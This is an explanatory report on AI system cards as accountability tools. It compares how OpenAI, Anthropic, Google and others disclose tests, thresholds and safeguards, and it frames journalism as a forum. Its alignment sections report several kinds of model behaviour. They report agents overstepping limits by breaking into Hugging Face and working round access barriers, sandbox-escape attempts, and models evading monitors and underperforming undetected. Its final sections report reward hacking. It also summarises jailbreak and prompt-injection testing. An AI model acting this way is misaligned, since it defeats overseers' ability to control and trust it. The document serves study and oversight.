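# Journalism and system cards as accountability tools for frontier AI developers

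## What is a system card, and what would make it a tool of accountability?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, usually at release. It describes what the model can do, how the company and any outside testers examined it, what risks they found and why the company judged the model safe enough to release. Some developers call it a model card. The report matters most when it comes from a frontier developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People outside these companies have few other documents to rely on.

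OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 is a fair example of how a system card reaches its readers. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promoted better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost, with a section on safety and alignment just before the prices. On a separate website, OpenAI posted the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and the measures meant to contain those abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the launch in the context of a bad autumn, in which OpenAI had held back the previous version of Astra and briefly paused training of its most capable systems. The next morning, a smaller outlet, EconoTimes, ran *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2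 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a story based on the card's danger ratings.

Such days are frequent. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 1 January and 18 November 2026, or nearly one a week.

### How a developer decides that a model is safe to release

The ratings in the GPT-6.2 card come from comparing evaluation results with capability thresholds. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of hacking problems. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users, and restricting who gets access.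 The developer sets out the thresholds in its safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI concluded that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to do the work of AI research. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

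A system card contains an argument as well as a set of facts. The argument is that tests gave certain results, that these results put the model above or below a threshold, and that the safeguards are sufficient for a model on that side of the threshold. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A test may miss an ability the model has, the company may have set the threshold at an odd level, or a determined user may get around the safeguards.

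In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that large developers publish two documents. The first, a framework, would explain how the company assesses and reduces unreasonable risk, including chemical, biological and nuclear harms and harms from models acting against their developers' intentions. The second, a system card, would summarise the tests, results and safeguards for a particular model. The company would publish the card when it deploys the model and update it after any substantial revision to the model, with sensitive details redacted.

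### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine learning model include a record of one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues were concerned that models make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems did worse on darker-skinned women. Developers and users had learned of failures like these only after the models were in use, and any documentation that existed was of almost no help.

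The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses were the core of the card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well on average for women and for dark-skinned people but still fail dark-skinned women. They filled in two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

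That proposal gave model cards a purpose close to accountability and left developers to write them, and both features have lasted. Mitchell and colleagues counted among their readers policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card "to pursue remedies". But they accepted that companies might withhold proprietary details, and nobody could require a card to be complete. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a 2024 analysis of a large number of model cards by Liang and colleagues found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

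The word "system" came into use because a product is usually more than one trained model. Meta published what it called system cards in February 2022, reasoning that several models and some ordinary software often work together, and that a card for each model would not explain what the whole system does. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recounts this in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) and reports OpenAI's similar view that a system's effects depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model.

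OpenAI had by then applied the idea to a frontier model. The *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 credited both model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration, though it did not closely resemble either. It was 60 pages long, according to a post from the time on the forum LessWrong titled *GPT-4*, and dealt mainly with the model's dangers. It compared an early version of the model, which had few safety measures, with the version OpenAI launched, so readers could see roughly what the safety work had changed. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for weaknesses. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The test found that it probably could not yet do so.

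OpenAI was fairly open about the weak points of this exercise. It called the card "not comprehensive", said it had picked the examples by hand to illustrate particular concerns, and acknowledged that its experts came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and from academic or industry backgrounds. The card includes a good deal about what GPT-4 might do but very little about how OpenAI built it. In the accompanying technical report, as NTIA notes, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how it had assembled the training data.

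System cards have kept getting longer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, lists its assessment of dangerous capabilities as beginning on page 71.

### What the companies promised to publish

OpenAI was under no obligation to write the GPT-4 card. The first general promise came four months later, on 21 July 2023, when President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists these seven companies in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

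Of the eight commitments, the sixth bears on system cards. The companies promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases within scope, according to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each report was to include the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The companies had to disclose only as much about dangerous capabilities as they could responsibly make public.

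The commitments covered only models "within scope", meaning those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" refers to July 2023, the promise covers nearly every serious model released since. If the frontier moves with each release, a company has to report only on models that surpass all earlier ones. The commitment also contained no deadline. The unclear scope and the missing deadline both mattered by 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* compared these cases with the 2023 promise, and acknowledged the argument that the commitments had never required a report on release day.

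The Seoul commitments of May 2024 concerned policies more than individual models. The first sixteen signatories were the seven companies from the first White House announcement and IBM, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024). In the text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it.

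Signatories also reaffirmed the earlier practice of reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations, and promised to be transparent about how they carried out their other commitments. They exempted disclosures that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company decides, at least initially, whether an exemption applies.

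Together, the two sets of promises let outsiders compare, for the first time, the rule in a company's framework with the card's description of how the company applied it. But the promises included little about what would happen if the two did not match. The AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Some now exist, including California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a frontier model.

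### What accountability requires

Companies and governments both use the word "accountability" for these documents, often meaning little more than openness. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union governance. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public officials and agencies in mind, but the definition works well enough for a company.

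He insists on the last condition because the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. But he defines consequences broadly, to include fines, prosecutions and the damage to an official's reputation when she has to explain herself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman or an audit office can expose waste without any power to stop it, and leave a parliament to apply the pressure.

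A system card supplies the explanation in this scheme, but a card that is only posted on a website meets few of the other conditions. Bovens requires the actor to address a specific forum, and he excludes information given to the general public, which fairly describes a card. He also requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward. An informal or self-imposed duty is enough, so the voluntary commitments may have created one, but an actor that remains free to give any account it likes does not qualify. The commitments set no fixed format or deadline, so the companies kept much of that freedom.

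NTIA calls disclosure an "accountability input" and considers it less useful when the discloser decides what goes in. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with percentages, but for Llama 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader cannot tell from the documents whether Meta had something to hide, a commercial reason for saying less, or no particular reason. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer about companies that "do the homework and grade the homework".

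Disclosure may make a company more careful even when nobody ends up responding, because the company anticipates that readers could react. Bovens allows that accountability works partly by anticipation. But if no reader could ever impose consequences on the company, it is hard to see why the prospect of being read would change its conduct.

Researchers and specialist writers could be the forum, since they already read the cards. After the November release, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the card chapter by chapter in his newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. He was more troubled by OpenAI's report that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently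 in use, and Mowshowitz concluded that similar test scores from one model to the next meant OpenAI was losing ground. *Model Cards*, by a group called Free Systems, turns system cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting.

This is questioning and judgement of the kind Bovens describes. But such readers have no power over the company, which has no duty to answer a newsletter. Lawmakers can summon executives and pass statutes, but they need someone to tell them which page of a long technical document deserves a hearing. The press falls somewhere between the two. Bovens names a journalist among his examples of a forum, and a reporter can question a company and publish its answer or its refusal to give one. A newspaper can directly impose only bad publicity. Any heavier consequence has to come from customers, investors, courts or legislators who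 read the story, much as an audit office relies on a parliament to act on its findings.

### Two kinds of reporting

Journalists contribute to this in two ways that call for different skills. One, which makes up much of their work on system cards, is reporting what the developer has published. In the EconoTimes story on GPT-6.2, for example, the reporter passed on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. Bloomberg went further by reminding readers of the version that OpenAI had held back, but the reasons it gave for that decision were OpenAI's own. This reporting brings the explanation to people who would never open the card. Its quality depends on whether the reporter understood the card, and it repeats the developer's errors and omissions.

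Reporters also find out what developers have not published, through sources, leaked documents or by asking a third party. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited that report in May, when companies made the next round of promises. Because a system card covers one company's model, finding out whether four companies had kept a joint promise to a government required a reporter to ask.

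## What do current system cards contain, and how much do developers differ?

Two cards from September 2026 illustrate what a long system card now contains. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it announced the model's release, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic (2026) also summarises its cards in plainer language on its Transparency Hub website.

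The two companies cover much the same subjects: how they trained the model, whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it keeps to its limits when working unsupervised, how dangerous its abilities are, and what protections they have added. But they measure them differently, so a reader can usually compare a model with its predecessor but seldom with a competitor's model.

### Training data, refusals and jailbreaks

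Both companies are brief about training data. OpenAI says in one sentence that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of that chapter explains in general terms how the model learned to reason before it answers. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5.5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data that other models generated. Neither description names a dataset or gives an amount. Anthropic explained in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released six days after Opus 5.5, that the user data may come from feedback, bug reports or people who had explicitly agreed to its use. The Opus 5.5 summary doesn't include this explanation.

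OpenAI reports far more numbers on refusals. It builds its main test from difficult conversations with real users, chosen because existing models were not handling them well. The test measures the share of responses that stay within OpenAI's policies, and Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and that readers should generally not compare them with scores in its earlier cards because the tests keep changing.

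Anthropic measures the same two things with its own questions. On single requests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic reports some results both for the model as programmers access it and for the claude.ai website, where the company adds standing instructions. For example, on requests that could reinforce disordered eating, the harmless response rate through programmers' access was 95.64% for Opus 5.5 and 96.89% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, the difference was within the margin of error. A company that builds its own product on the model does not get Anthropic's standing instructions and would have to write similar ones itself.

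A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and hacking. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra could not pass those just by having learned that attacker's patterns. In a harder test, the attacker could read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI ran both tests without the filters it uses in its products, so they measure only one layer of protection, the model's own refusals.

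Prompt injection is a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for somebody else. The two companies' results are close to comparable because both used attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI estimates the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic estimates it at 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Different attacks could explain the gap, since neither company's description establishes that the two sets were the same, so these figures don't show that Opus 5.5 is about eight times as hard to fool. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic left its extra protections off, but that difference should have helped Astra and so doesn't explain the gap.

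### Alignment tests

In these documents, alignment means roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intended. It matters most when the model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer for hours at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Incidents in cybersecurity testing also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from its models' unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low".

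OpenAI designed one of its new tests after the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark central to the incident, and planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test was narrow, with two planted services, and that Astra's zero rate does not prove it would respect every boundary in real use.

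Astra did less well on everyday obstacles. OpenAI placed the models in simulated office work just after they had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and counted how often they looked for a way round it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It recorded roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

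The card reports one clearly unfavourable finding, that Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI flagged Codex runs by judging the chain of thought, which it found harder to monitor in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

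Anthropic's tests have a similar purpose but a different design. In one, a Claude model acts as an investigator and invents situations that might tempt Opus 5.5 to break out of its sandbox, a walled-off computer environment. Anthropic reports attempts in 1.5% of cases and rates all of them as low severity. It also tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden task without an automated monitor catching it. According to the Opus 5.5 summary, the monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's reasoning. The result with the reasoning hidden is missing from that summary but appears in the one for Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. In that condition, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic's monitors do read the reasoning in practice, so 49% is not an estimate of how often the model would evade them today, but it does show how much the monitor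 relies on access to the reasoning.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

A system card's chapters on dangerous capabilities have to justify the release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing such documents from four developers, proposes the sensible standard that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to an account of the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgement.

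Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. "CB-2" concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it found the model broadly as capable on this measure as earlier models it had treated that way. The safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations in real time and are designed to block help with making these weapons.

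The phrase "treated as having CB-1 capabilities" describes a precaution more than a finding, and it does not mean that tests proved the model can help build a weapon. In its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from three weeks earlier, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold.

Anthropic concluded, however, that Opus 5.5 did not have CB-2 capabilities because it could not substitute for scarce human experts. The model performed similarly to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold because of specific weaknesses, and experts who probed Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on the abstracts of papers, and made errors that users without the right expertise failed to notice.

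Anthropic nevertheless applied broader biological safeguards than it used for Sonnet 5.5, restricting some help with research that could be used for good or harm. These safeguards are stricter than the CB-1 rating alone would explain. To follow the CB-2 argument fully, a reader also needs Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards.

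Anthropic's evidence on AI research is easier to check. It tested Opus 5.5 on real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Before any model could replace its research staff, Anthropic estimated that one able to do so would score about 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic also reports that AI has not doubled the pace of its development for a sustained period. It describes the findings of METR, an independent tester, as consistent with its own.

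OpenAI's main claim about Astra, made without hedging, concerns hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that meeting the company's Critical threshold means the model can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. A perfect score means that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. It does not show whether the model can break into well-protected systems, as the threshold requires. On ExploitGym, by contrast, Astra solved its assigned problem just 1.3% of the time, but OpenAI had selected the hardest problems, some perhaps impossible.

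OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and added safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model doing harm on its own initiative. Under its framework, a model this capable needs protection even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, isolated its training and testing more strictly, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. For customers, it added monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and trained the model to refuse more when a user looks high-risk. OpenAI released the model with these measures in place.

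Anthropic came to a milder conclusion about Opus 5.5. It found that the model matched or beat the company's earlier leading models on every hacking evaluation in the card, but saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. Even so, the company redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Readers can't tell from the two conclusions which model is better at hacking, because each company set its own threshold and chose its own tests.

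Both companies involved outside organizations to some extent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as evaluators that tested the model before release. OpenAI names Gray Swan for the prompt injection test.

### Cards that change after release

A system card can change within weeks of release. OpenAI logs its revisions to the Astra card. On 9 September it added caveats to the alignment chapter, including a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also rewrote a section on models that reason about how someone will grade them, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected some health results that had come from a misconfigured test. Anyone who wrote about the card on release day used a version that lacked the caveats and contained some incorrect health results.

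On 22 September OpenAI also added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. By November it had published the separate card for GPT-6.2.

Anthropic has published separate cards for the smaller models in the same family. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the first Sonnet model to launch with safeguards against misuse for hacking like those on Anthropic's most capable models, because its hacking abilities had reached the level of Opus 5's. Anthropic ran only automated tests on biological and chemical weapons for Haiku 5.5, without the tests involving human experts and participants, because the model was much less capable than frontier models. A shorter assessment of a weaker model is reasonable if the company is right about which models are weaker.

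### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its evaluations in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, so a reader who finds only the model card may think Google has published less than it has. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the safety report was the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google also takes what it calls an exploratory approach to misalignment.

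Google DeepMind lists 53 cards on its website. The card for its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, was updated on 13 October 2026, and the one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. Every dated entry is labelled "updated", so the list does not show when Google first published a card or whether it did so before people could use the model.

Some of these cards are very short. The section on known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* mentions hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), occasional slowness, and the date at which the model's knowledge ends. For more about limitations, and for the rules on acceptable use, it refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. This avoids repetition if little has changed between the two models, but readers have to rely on Google's judgment about that.

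The practice goes back to at least 2025, when Google told Fortune that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert pointed out that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity might then not get their own evaluations, even though adapting a model can change its behaviour markedly. Google has also said less about who tests its models. Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3, because testers whose names were public could at least have confirmed the basic facts on release day.

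xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covers fewer headings. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses the model's behaviour under malicious use and loss of control. It then tests for abilities that could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation, following xAI's own framework. Automated AI research, on which both Anthropic and OpenAI set a threshold, is not among the risk areas that xAI lists in its introduction.

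Meta appears to report more than it used to. Its April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune, and safety experts criticised both. For Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in 2026, Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes that report alongside the cards and reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

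### What the number of pages shows

System cards vary widely in length. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, notes on the card by the software vendor Bike4Mind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is reported to be 77 pages and Google's Gemini 3 card 26, but the origin of these two counts is unclear and they may be only approximate.

Even accurate page counts may not be directly comparable. The 26-page figure for Google, if correct, may exclude the separate framework report. The Fable 5 card covers two configurations of one model, and the Astra card gets longer each time OpenAI adds an appendix.

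A card's length is some evidence of effort, because a company has to run tests before it can report them. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what seven developers had reported. It found a "high level of detail" in the biology and chemistry reporting for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which covered more than ten evaluations, with human and AI scores for comparison, over 16 pages of the card. It rated the detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate". Readers of the longer account can see which tests the company chose and disagree with the choice.

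But a long card can still withhold important results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz much preferred Anthropic's 150-page card to Google's brief one for Gemini 3, but found that Anthropic too had described some tests without giving their results. Length also hinders accountability, since few reporters on deadline will read 319 pages.

### Broader counts, and models anyone can download

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they have disclosed particular facts, rather than on how much they have written. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, covering what went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. In the first edition, in 2023, the researchers used public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit information,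 some of it not previously public, and the average rose to 58, before falling to 40 in 2025.

The three averages do not establish a collapse in openness or any other trend, because the researchers changed the indicators for the 2025 edition and the group of companies varied from year to year. In 2025, the average company met well under half of that year's standard. The index also covers much more than safety, so a company with excellent safety tests can still lose points for being vague about its training data, as both September cards are.

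In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, made a narrower count of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers. It found safety results for the specific model in 31 cases, or under 4%, and in only 9 had the developer published them by launch. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count does not measure the gap between Chinese and American developers. The average of about 95 releases per developer suggests that many were minor variants. American companies do not always test minor variants separately either, as Google's "once per model family" shows. Still, even if most of the 857 releases deserved no card, 31 is so few that many substantial models would lack one.

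Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Much of the safety case for Astra and Opus 5.5 rests on filters, monitoring and restricted access, which work because customers reach the model through systems run by the developer or its partners. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer impose these safeguards, and users can also retrain the model to refuse less. A useful card for an open-weight model would therefore report test results for what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The developer needs to publish these results before release, because it cannot recall the model afterwards.

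Developers' safety reporting is uneven. The Future of Life Institute found no biology or chemistry evaluations for R1, the open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Google, by contrast, lists cards for 15 models in Gemma, its open-weight family, though the cards may not cover dangerous capabilities. Some safety results for Chinese models come from competitors. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests on Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, and published a chart comparing them with Claude.

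## What can an outsider check in a system card, and how?

Anthropic could run prompt injection tests on its Chinese competitors' models without their permission because it needed only access to the models and a set of attacks. Some claims in a system card are even easier to check, because a careful reader can compare them with other parts of the card or with another public document. Other claims depend on material that only the developer has, so an outsider can at most judge whether the developer has said enough about it.

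### Checks that need only the documents

The simplest check is whether a card exists and when it appeared. Company websites don't always answer this, as Google DeepMind's "updated" labels show, so checking whether a card was online on release day may require a copy saved at the time. If a company doesn't keep a revision log like the one for the Astra card, saved copies also show what it has changed.

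A reader can also compare a card with what the company promised to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests, quotes two such promises. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. Anthropic promised to release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, but not sensitive details. It is easier to hold OpenAI to its promise, because anyone can look in the GPT-6.2 card and find the evaluations for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, whereas Anthropic decides which information is key. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a similar comparison.

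Two documents from the same company may also include different information. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5, for example, omits the less reassuring number from the monitoring test, which its summary for Haiku 5.5 includes. The omission doesn't show bad faith, but someone who read only the Opus summary would have missed that number.

Reading can also expose an unfair comparison. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) examines how developers presented their test scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, but not the other models in the chart. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. A newer version beat Opus on more than half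 of the benchmarks for which both had scores. All of the published figures were accurate, and in Chan's experience specific claims about scores almost always are, while the headline claims mislead.

Chan also reanalysed OpenAI's safety test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. The test covered five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages, and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate experiments. Running several experiments raises the chance of a fluke, so statisticians ask for stronger evidence from each one, and by that standard OpenAI found no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that, taken together, they showed a significant benefit to people with some expertise. Statisticians might reasonably disagree about whether to combine the stages,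 but OpenAI had published enough for an outsider to raise the question.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces this kind of reading to three questions: what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. For instance, a good score on multiple-choice science questions supports a claim that a model can answer such questions, but gives much weaker support to a claim about scientific reasoning in general.

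### Checks that need the released model

Anyone who can use a model can observe how it behaves. Gray Swan, the security firm whose attacks both OpenAI and Anthropic used, also publishes its own tests of frontier models. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions.

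However, repeating a test may not give a clear answer. Gray Swan's best result for prompt injection was 2.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon, with the Claude models close behind. Anthropic reported 1.0% for Opus 5.5, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Gray Swan's results. To confirm or refute Anthropic's figure, an outsider would need to use the same attacks on the same version of the model.

It can be hard for an outsider even to establish which version of a model they are testing. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes scoring AI providers on whether customers can select an exact version that will not change without notice, and whether the system returns a version identifier with its answers. Without these, a different result may simply come from a different model. Researchers often fail to record the version precisely. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and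 found that only seven gave a dated version or something about as precise. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original test.

An outsider can refute a developer's claim that a model can't do something by getting the model to do it, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The outsider may have used poor prompts, or may have run into refusals and filters that the developer had switched off for its own tests. Results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than changes of model version.

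Developers report most frontier benchmark scores themselves, and independent verification follows weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Major releases come nearly every week, so a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes checking it.

### Two correct scores for the same model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores depend on how few actions the player uses compared with humans. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported the same 99.9% and a second score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

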